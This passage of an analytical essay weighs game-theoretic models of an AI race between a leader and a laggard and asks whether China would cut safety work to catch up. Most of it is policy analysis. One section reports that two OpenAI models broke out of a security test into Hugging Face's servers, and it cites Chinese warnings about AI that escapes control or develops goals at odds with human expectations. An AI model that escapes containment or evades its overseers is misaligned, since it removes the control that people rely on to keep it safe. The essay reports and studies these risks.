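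The most useful of those ideas is that a laggard may react more to what the leader does than to the gap between them. But the players saw every move their rival made, along with the rival's progress and accumulated risk. Governments can't observe most of a rival's safety work, so a laggard would be reacting to what it believes the leader is doing and could cut its own safety work in response to cuts the leader never made.

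## Models of an AI race with a leader and a laggard

The finishing-date example treated the leader's progress as fixed. A real leader may anticipate a desperate rival and cut its own safety work, or it may slow down because its lead is secure. Game theorists allow for this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. Several researchers have modelled AI races this way, and they disagree about whether a wider capability gap makes an AI disaster more likely.

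### A leader that only has to stay ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the simple model that later work usually starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

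A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse a rival's victory is for the team than its own. The value of a safe defeat, *d*, is therefore 1 − *e*. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. The leader's choice of safety level, *s*, depends on what would tempt the laggard to overtake. The capability gap between the two teams is Δ.

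To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It is indifferent between the two when

*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, because the laggard would gain by overtaking if the leader were any more careful. If Δ/*e* is greater than 1, the leader sets its safety level at 1.

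| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A wider gap is safer at either level of enmity. The laggard never wins, so it never causes the disaster. The danger comes from the leader cutting its safety work so that the laggard cannot overtake it, and the leader has to cut less when the laggard is further behind.

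Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 80% with two teams and 90% with five.

These results depend on the assumption that the higher score always wins. A laggard in this model can't gamble on an unlikely win, because it knows in advance whether a given cut in safety will put it ahead. The model therefore doesn't cover gambling for resurrection, although it does explain how a laggard can make a leader reckless.

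Armstrong and his co-authors also leave out enmity above 1, which would mean that a team preferred an AI disaster to its rival's victory. A ruler who expected a victorious rival to destroy the country might have that preference, and the formula does not cover this case.

They do consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. With two teams, a team of capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At enmity 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1, while one with 0.8 chooses 0.4. Weaker teams therefore take more risk, but a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker.

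### A race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same choices and payoffs for two states but allow the state with the lower score to win sometimes. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in the score matters. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the earlier one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology only refines an existing one.

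They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then buys a larger increase in the chance of winning. The calculation is simplest at enmity 1, where a state values nothing except its own success. A state that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its win is then more likely to end in disaster. The two effects balance when

*s* = 1 / (*m* × the rival's chance of winning),

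or at 1 if that formula gives more than 1. The likelier the rival is to win, the less safety work a state does.

The table applies the model to two states with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities. A capability gap of 1 is the largest a state could close by dropping all its precautions.

| Gap | Chance of disaster if *m* = 2 | If *m* = 10 | If the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
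| 0 | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 51% | 40% |
| 1 | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | near 0% | 0% |

When decisiveness is 10 or more, every increase in the gap makes the race safer, but when it is 2, a moderate gap is more dangerous than a tie. Tied states take no risks when decisiveness is 2, because lowering safety would add too little to their chance of winning. A state that is 0.6 behind lowers its safety level to 0.75 while the leader stays at 1, and the laggard wins a third of the time by luck.

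The laggard causes all of the danger in that case. It is gambling for resurrection, though fairly mildly, and only because it has nothing to lose. At enmity 0.5, neither state in the same race would cut any safety work, however wide the gap between them.

Enmity also determines whether a laggard becomes more careful when it learns it is far behind. With decisiveness of 10 and enmity of 1, the laggard's safety level falls from 0.20 at a tie to 0.12 at a gap of 0.6. With enmity of 0.5, it rises from 0.40 to 0.61, because the laggard would rather lose safely than take a large risk for a small chance of winning. The overall danger falls in both cases, since the laggard wins less often and the leader can be more careful.

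Knowing more about a rival can make the race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states that know both their own and their rival's capability with states that know only their own. States that discover a wide gap tend to compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their safety work sharply. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer if decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is higher.

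They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had been wrong. By then they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. On this account, the United States took risks because it wrongly thought it was losing.

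But the case is poor evidence that accurate information calms a race. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of how much safety work either side cut.

### A laggard that can wait

States in these two models choose a safety level once and then find out who has won. A real laggard can also wait and see whether it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose when to deploy a risky technology. Each state can deploy it at once or wait until it has learned how to reduce the risks. If it waits, its rival may win first, but a disaster harms both states.

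In this model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable holds back, using the risky technology only if it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is closer to the leader in capability cuts corners while it is still behind. In that case, the risk to both states falls if the laggard catches up.

A simplified version of the choice shows why hostility and capability both matter. Suppose the laggard will lose safely if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *r*. Otherwise the attempt fails and it loses safely anyway. Winning instead of losing safely is worth *e* to the laggard, and a disaster instead of a safe defeat costs it 1 − *e*. It should deploy if

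*w* × *e* is greater than *r* × (1 − *e*).

If the risk of disaster is 10%, a laggard with enmity of 0.3 needs a better than 23% chance of winning to justify taking that risk. One with enmity of 0.9 needs only a little more than 1%. A laggard with only a 0.5% chance should wait in both cases.

Catching up makes a very hostile laggard more careful because it has less reason to gamble. It understands the technology better, so it can get the same performance with less risk, and it no longer faces almost certain defeat if it waits. A moderately hostile laggard takes no risks while it is behind. Catching up gives it, like the leader, a reason to deploy, which raises the shared risk.

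A very hostile laggard is therefore most dangerous when it is a moderate distance behind, as in the finishing-date example. Closing the gap or widening it far enough would reduce the risk. But the model doesn't specify how many months a moderate distance is for a real state, and someone who tried to push a rival further behind could easily leave it in the most dangerous position.

Stafford and colleagues also warn that making a technology safer can tempt states to use it, an effect called risk compensation. In the simplified version, a laggard with enmity of 0.3 and a 20% chance of winning will wait if the risk of disaster is 10%. If researchers reduce that risk to 8%, the laggard deploys, which raises the actual chance of disaster from zero to 8%. This can happen only while states are holding back. If they are already deploying the riskiest version, making it safer lowers the chance of disaster.

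### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race or pause. The prize is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically useful mental work. In the model, the chance of disaster is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins.

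The pause is a temporary halt for safety. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if its rival races. When both states make the same choice, the leader is more likely to win, though the laggard can win by luck.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. Roussel and colleagues present their freedom to set *C* above 1 as a departure from the 2013 model, but it matters less than it seems. If the payoffs are rescaled so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1, enmity is simply

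*e* = *W* / (1 + *C*).

A worse disaster is therefore equivalent to lower enmity. For example, enmity is 0.2 when *W* is 1 and *C* is 4. The more important changes are that luck can decide the race and that states have two options, with no intermediate safety level.

The table uses their formulas to show which choices are stable when the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part (their uncertainty setting of 0.1).

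| Gap | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |
| 0.6 | never | *C* below 4.2 | never | above 4.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four regions Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. In the Trust region, each state would pause if it were confident that the other would too, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In the Subversion region, the leader is confident enough of winning to prefer safety, and the laggard uses the opportunity to catch up.

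As the gap widens, it takes less fear of disaster to make the leader pause and more to make the laggard pause. Suppose *C* is 2. If the two states are level, they may both pause, with no risk of disaster, or both race, with a 15% chance of it. At a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard wins 38% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 6%. At a gap of 0.6, the laggard still races but wins only about 1% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 0.2%.

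A laggard with almost no chance of winning therefore races in this model, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it waits. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a laggard that races and loses is no worse off than one that pauses and loses. As its chance of winning shrinks, so does its chance of causing a disaster, and racing stays just as attractive. In the deployment model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such a laggard can still cause a disaster by trying to win.

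Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own superintelligence. If that AI could also cause a disaster, a state that expected to lose would have more reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues test something similar by letting both the winner's and the loser's safety levels affect the risk. When enmity is somewhat below 1, weak states become more careful. But each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own safety work, so stronger states do less of it, and the overall risk rises.

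### A laggard that adds no danger

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing firms would do this voluntarily. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In this model, the race has no finish line. Each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 and 1. It earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than a firm's full speed. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it is possible only while the more capable AI is ahead of that safety knowledge.

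Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two possible equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard goes at full speed and the leader eventually slows down or stops so that the laggard can catch up. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, provided they haven't already gone too far beyond it.

The laggard can race without adding any risk until it overtakes the leader, because only the more capable AI creates danger. In one example, safety knowledge advances at half a firm's full speed. The leader starts with a capability of 0.2, the highest level that is safe at that point, and the laggard starts at 0.1. If the leader moves at half speed and the laggard at full speed, they meet at 0.3 after 0.2 units of time, and no disaster is possible along the way.

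Whether the leader waits depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. If the laggard will then slow down too, waiting leads to permanent safety, but if it will race regardless, waiting only gives away the lead. In the example, a leader facing a rival that will race regardless earns 0.3396 by waiting and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing at once. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would be better off pacing.

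How dangerous racing is determines which equilibria exist. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and λ a summary measure of the hazard from racing. Then

- the pacing equilibrium exists if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β);
- the racing equilibrium exists if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α.

In the example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either equilibrium is possible. If the hazard were above 1, racing at all times would no longer be an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slowed down.

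Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in the pacing equilibrium, widening the gap between the firms can make a leader that was pausing start to race, but never the reverse. A leader that waits for a more distant laggard gives up a bigger advantage and must wait longer before both firms pace together.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its newest models for a time can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the time they can hide their models is short enough. This is a practical problem because the American companies have unreleased models.

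The model is somewhat reassuring about a laggard that simply works faster, but it is of little use for judging one that gambles. Progress in the model is certain at any given speed, so a laggard cannot bet on an unlikely breakthrough. A less capable AI is also harmless by assumption, however carelessly its makers built it.

### Why the models disagree about the gap

The table compares what happens in each model when the leader pulls further ahead.

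| Model | Behaviour as the gap widens | Chance of disaster | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader becomes more careful, and the laggard never wins | Falls | The higher score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The leader becomes more careful or stays fully safe, and the laggard's response depends on enmity | Falls in a decisive race, but can rise and then fall in one that depends on luck | A laggard can win by luck |
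| Stafford and colleagues | A very hostile laggard cuts corners at a moderate gap and waits at a wide one | Rises, then falls, if the laggard is very hostile; otherwise falls | States can wait and learn to reduce the risk |
| Roussel and colleagues | The leader becomes readier to pause and the laggard readier to race | Lower than if both race, higher than if both pause | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
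| Fudenberg and Koh | The laggard races at any gap in the pacing equilibrium, and the leader becomes no readier to wait | Unchanged, or higher if the leader stops waiting | Only the more capable AI creates danger |

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from how they treat luck. If the side with the higher score always wins, a laggard can do harm only by making the leader afraid of losing, and a wide gap removes that fear. If a laggard can win from behind by luck, it may take risks that the leader has no reason to match, so a moderate gap can be worse than a tie.

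Leaders behave differently across these models because they are competing for different things. In the models with a single prize, a leader that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety and still expect to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend on the size of the lead at every moment, so a leader that slows down immediately starts to lose profit. The single-prize models suit a leader that expects AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, while Fudenberg and Koh's model suits companies selling AI to customers.

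The models also differ about ties. A tie is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model because either team could take the lead with a small cut in safety. But in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competing labs that publish every advance immediately slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because none of them can get ahead. In his illustrative figures, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. A tie is therefore dangerous when someone can still pull ahead, which matters for any pact to share knowledge.

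For a state that is far behind, the most important assumption is whether being reckless can cause a disaster even if the state loses. The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits a race that ends when one side builds a superintelligence and stops everyone else, but not one in which the state that comes second still builds and uses powerful AI. In the second kind of race, a state that is far behind has more reason to be careful, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, provided that a safe defeat would leave it something worth keeping.

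The results of the four models that include enmity, or something equivalent, are more consistent about the effect of enmity than about the effect of the gap between leader and laggard. In each model, a laggard that could tolerate its rival's victory is less willing to risk a disaster to prevent it. Predicting whether China would gamble therefore requires some idea of how bad its rulers think an American victory would be for them, not just a measure of how far behind it is in months or chips.

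## Whether the laggard believes the winner takes all

Unlike the owners of an insolvent bank, a state that cuts safety work risks losing whatever it would have kept after a safe defeat. The more it expects to keep, the less risk it should accept, and that expectation depends largely on whether it thinks the winner of the race takes everything.

### The condition for gambling

As before, victory is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a safe defeat *d*. The rule from the simplified deployment choice, where enmity stood for 1 − *d*, also covers a laggard that might win without gambling. Suppose the gamble raises its chance of winning by *g* and adds a chance *r* that its own AI causes a disaster, both at the expense of its chance of a safe defeat. On average the laggard gains *g*(1 − *d*) and loses *rd*, so the gamble pays if

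*r* is less than *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

If a disaster is worse than 0, say −*C*, the limit falls to *g*(1 − *d*)/(*d* + *C*).

The table gives the largest added chance of disaster worth accepting when the gamble raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

| Value of a safe defeat | If a disaster is worth 0 | If −1 | If −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
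| 0.1 | 45% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 0 | no limit | 5% | 0.6% |

How bad the laggard thinks defeat would be matters much more than how much the gamble would help. A gamble that helps twice as much justifies twice the risk, but if victory is worth 1 and disaster 0, lowering the value of a safe defeat from 0.9 to 0.1 justifies 81 times the risk.

A state that thinks a disaster would be far worse than any defeat should accept very little risk, however much it dreads losing. In the last column, the limit is at most 0.6%.

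If defeat is as bad as disaster, any improvement in the chance of winning justifies any risk. If defeat is worse than disaster, the state should accept some risk of disaster just to stop its rival from winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that it could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". If disaster is worth 0, accepting even a 10% risk of it to raise the chance of winning by 5 percentage points would make sense only to officials who thought a safe defeat was worth at most a third as much as a victory.

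The laggard also has more reason to take risks if it thinks the leader is reckless. Suppose a safe defeat is worth 0.5, but the laggard thinks a victorious leader has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Losing is then worth 0.4 on average, and the limit on the laggard's own risk rises from 5% to 7.5%.

### Why the first to superintelligence might dominate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Mateusz explains in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Bostrom meant an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". A laggard that expects the winner to gain such an advantage, and to use it harshly, should value defeat at close to zero.

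*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning before criticising it. AGI could do most or all human work, and large numbers of AGI systems could speed up science and economic growth. A country with far better technology and a far bigger economy could then build a far stronger military. This might happen very quickly if there were an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone else to close.

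The winner would still face its rival's nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stopped every missile. Either would leave the loser unable to deter an attack.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put this argument to a wide audience in 2024, writing that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The same year, Dario Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI first and keep the key chips from their rivals. Under this plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, authoritarian countries could adopt liberal democracy in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military.

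Senior American officials now talk in similar terms. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Thompson (2026) interviewed Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for *How China Thinks About AI*. Sheehan describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as arguing that losing to China would be the end, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient.

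### Why it might not

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI progress would let the winner take all. A very advanced AI might defeat a country that had only today's models, but not one whose models were only slightly less advanced. The winner would therefore need a large lead, and followers have several ways to prevent one. They can distil the leader's models or steal them. AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level can stop a determined state. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

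Turning better software into military power also takes time. An army needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than AI models. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. That is longer than the gap between American and Chinese models, which he puts at two or three months and most estimates put at four to eight.

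James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. A much stronger state also can't always impose its will on a weaker one. Mateusz gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples, and China is far closer to the United States in strength than any of those opponents were.

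An intelligence explosion may not help the winner either. The faster AI improves, the greater the chance that its makers lose control of it, and a state that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate anyone.

The atomic bomb is the usual precedent, but it supports both sides. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese companies to develop superintelligence soon after the United States does, as other countries did with the bomb. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, replies that getting the bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, though coming second mattered less in the Cold War. The value of a short lead therefore depends partly on whether the country ahead is willing to use it at once.

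Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider their objections conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly. They are right to be cautious, because a fast enough intelligence explosion would overcome several of the objections. But if the objections hold, defeat is much less frightening, because the loser can't be dominated and may catch up later. Graylin expects a long contest over who uses AI most widely, with no finish line. In such a contest, a safe defeat in the race for the best model might be worth 0.9.

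### What the Party and the state have published

China's main policy documents treat AI as a technology for the whole economy. The state planning commission has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the government's broadest AI plan, which aims to spread AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 commits the country only to exploring paths to general AI.

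The Chinese term for AGI, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", also suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough. An official who promises to develop it may not have superintelligence in mind.

Xi Jinping took a similar position in a speech at a conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. According to *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, AI is a new engine of growth and should be a trusted tool under human control. Xi said that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. But Ma reported in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (2026) that Xi's appearance was also a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

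Party publications admit that China is behind without describing this as a catastrophe or writing as if China had nothing left to lose. In June, the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript published an essay by the scholar Yang Jianlei as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang wrote that foreigners still control the supply of advanced training chips and that China is too used to following others. But he called AI a tool of production, not a new kind of mind, and argued that foreign pressure could push China towards a path that needs less computing power. Zhou Li (2026) was more confident in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, writing that the gap with the United States kept narrowing.

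Some Chinese writers do worry about domination. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete without letting their rivalry "harden into domination or permanent confrontation". So the idea is familiar, even if official plans are not based on it.

All of this is evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear. A secret belief that superintelligence would decide the world's future is unlikely to appear in an industrial plan. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't seem to be racing to superintelligence, but they limit that finding to its public words and behaviour. Mateusz found no clear statement from the Party on whether it wants AI that could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

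How the government uses its compute is better evidence, because acting on a false belief would hurt its own interests. Transformer found no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state AGI project would need. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying it. Graylin wrote in 2026 that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested none had been sold yet. A government that expected to lose everything by finishing second would have had a strong reason to buy as many as it could. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long contest in which having its own chip industry matters more than avoiding a few months' delay.

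### The warning about human survival

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, published on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, Zhong (2026) wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real danger. He blamed the American approach, which he said paid too little attention to safety.

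Qiushi went further in November, warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and might even threaten human survival. The article added that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

Analysts disagree about how much this means. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the language may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the journal did not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

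Official comment was quite different two months earlier, when China dismissed American AI leaders' September warnings of disaster as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

If China's rulers do come to believe in an intelligence explosion, they could become either more willing to gamble or less. The idea makes a disaster look worse, but it is also the main reason to think that the winner takes all. Suppose a ruler at first values a safe defeat at 0.9 and a disaster at 0, and so accepts up to a 0.6% risk of disaster for a gain of 5 points. If the ruler lowers the two values to 0.1 and −9, the limit hardly changes, at 0.5%. If the ruler lowers only the value of defeat, the limit rises to 45%. The most dangerous belief is therefore that superintelligence will be powerful enough to decide everything and easy enough to control.

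Zhong's criticism of the United States could also make a ruler more likely to gamble. In the earlier calculation, a laggard that expects the leader to cause a disaster has less to gain from accepting defeat.

### What Chinese AI companies want

The heads of several leading companies talk about AGI much more openly than the government does. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building it, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Transformer reports that the heads of Alibaba and Zhipu AI have also said they are pursuing AGI.

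Chinese AI companies have spent far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this is weak evidence of what the Chinese companies believe, because they also have less money and fewer chips.

Some Chinese companies are also interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

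Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of the experts Thompson interviewed, calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI than most people believe. But he says they see themselves as fast followers, who expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security and plan to build on that work. This plan makes sense only if coming second is worth something, so a company can be serious about AGI without believing that the winner takes all.

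Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers also tend to think AGI will need robots and experience of the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion in software. Development that depends on robots would probably be slower, giving a laggard more time to respond. Qian suggests that each country's vision reflects what it already has, since China has many robots and few advanced chips. If so, Chinese views could change with China's supply of advanced chips.

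Sheehan thinks China's leaders see AI as something that helps a huge range of industries. They lack interest in superintelligence even though, he says, AI is now by far the technology they care about most. American companies tend to treat every new result as a sign of how close AGI is, while China's leaders don't start from that conclusion when they look at the same results. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

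On the evidence available in late 2026, Sheehan's reading fits the government better and Chorzempa's fits the companies. The government's view matters more for predicting a national gamble, because the government could order the companies to pool their AI chips or skip safety work. But officials learn about AI partly from the people who build it, so the country's leaders could come to share the companies' ambitions.

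### Whether losing would threaten the Party

How bad defeat would be for China's rulers depends partly on whether they would stay in power. Goemans found that repressive dictators often survive a moderate defeat in war but not a disastrous one. If the AI race is a long contest over adoption, coming second would be a moderate defeat at most. China's rulers would have no lost battle to explain, and they could still use AI to raise growth and cope with an ageing population, the most urgent aims of the AI+ Initiative. Failing to spread AI through the economy would probably do the Party more political harm than having the second-best model.

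A decisive American advantage, however, could threaten the Chinese government's rule. Under Amodei's plan, authoritarian governments would have to give up their political system or face a stronger military. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government. A Chinese ruler who believed these plans were American policy would expect to lose power, even if ordinary Chinese people might live well enough after an American victory. The ruler's own *d* could then be close to zero while the country's was not.

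The Party's public worries are mostly about keeping political control rather than about losing the AI race. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on AI on September 13, 2026. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) uses it to argue that the Party worries most about AI weakening its control of politics. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) similarly describes officials who want AI widely used at home, but in forms they can monitor and steer.

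This concern gives the Party a reason for caution unrelated to human extinction. An AI that escaped its makers' control, or that helped people organise against the government, could end the Party's rule without harming most of the world. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in power might therefore count many smaller accidents as disasters. But the same ruler might spend more effort on censorship than on safety work that prevents a larger catastrophe.

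### How American talk could change the belief

A ruler can find gambling attractive without being certain that the winner takes all. Suppose victory is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a safe defeat is worth 0.1 if the winner takes all and 0.9 if not. A ruler who thinks there is a 10% chance that the winner takes all values defeat at 0.82, and should accept up to a 1.1% risk of disaster to raise the chance of victory by 5 percentage points. If American speeches raise the ruler's estimate to 50%, the limit rises to 5%.

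Beijing also learns about US intentions from talk of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs for two states. Each gets 3 if both hold back. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, while each gets 2 if both race. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does.

They reduce the payoff when both states race to 1, because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a decisive strategic advantage is uncertain. With these numbers, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. China could therefore go from being content to hold back to racing only because it became convinced that the United States would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure what a state should do when its rival is certain to race,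 since human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory.

Chinese officials do notice how American leaders talk about AI. When Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The US government's 2025 AI plan opened by describing a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting that summer said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

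One participant's complaint doesn't show that American talk has changed Chinese policy. Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons to pursue AGI, and the government has so far stayed focused on adoption despite years of American speeches about winning. Trump has also sent the opposite message. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short official account gave little detail.

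Claims about what the United States would do with a victory are probably more dangerous than claims about how powerful AI will be. Chinese rulers who believed in superintelligence could still decide against a gamble if they expected an American victory to leave China independent and the Party in power. A promise of American dominance would give them reason to doubt this.

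## Whether cutting safety work makes a laggard faster

A ruler who dreads defeat enough to gamble still needs a gamble that raises the chance of winning. Cutting safety work looks like one, because the people, chips and months that go into safety can't also go into building stronger models. But safety work has four parts, and a laggard would gain very different amounts by dropping each of them:

- research staff and compute, which a developer uses to work out how to make its AI behave as intended;
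- tests before release, which measure a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards;
- waiting time, when a developer postpones training or release until its precautions catch up;
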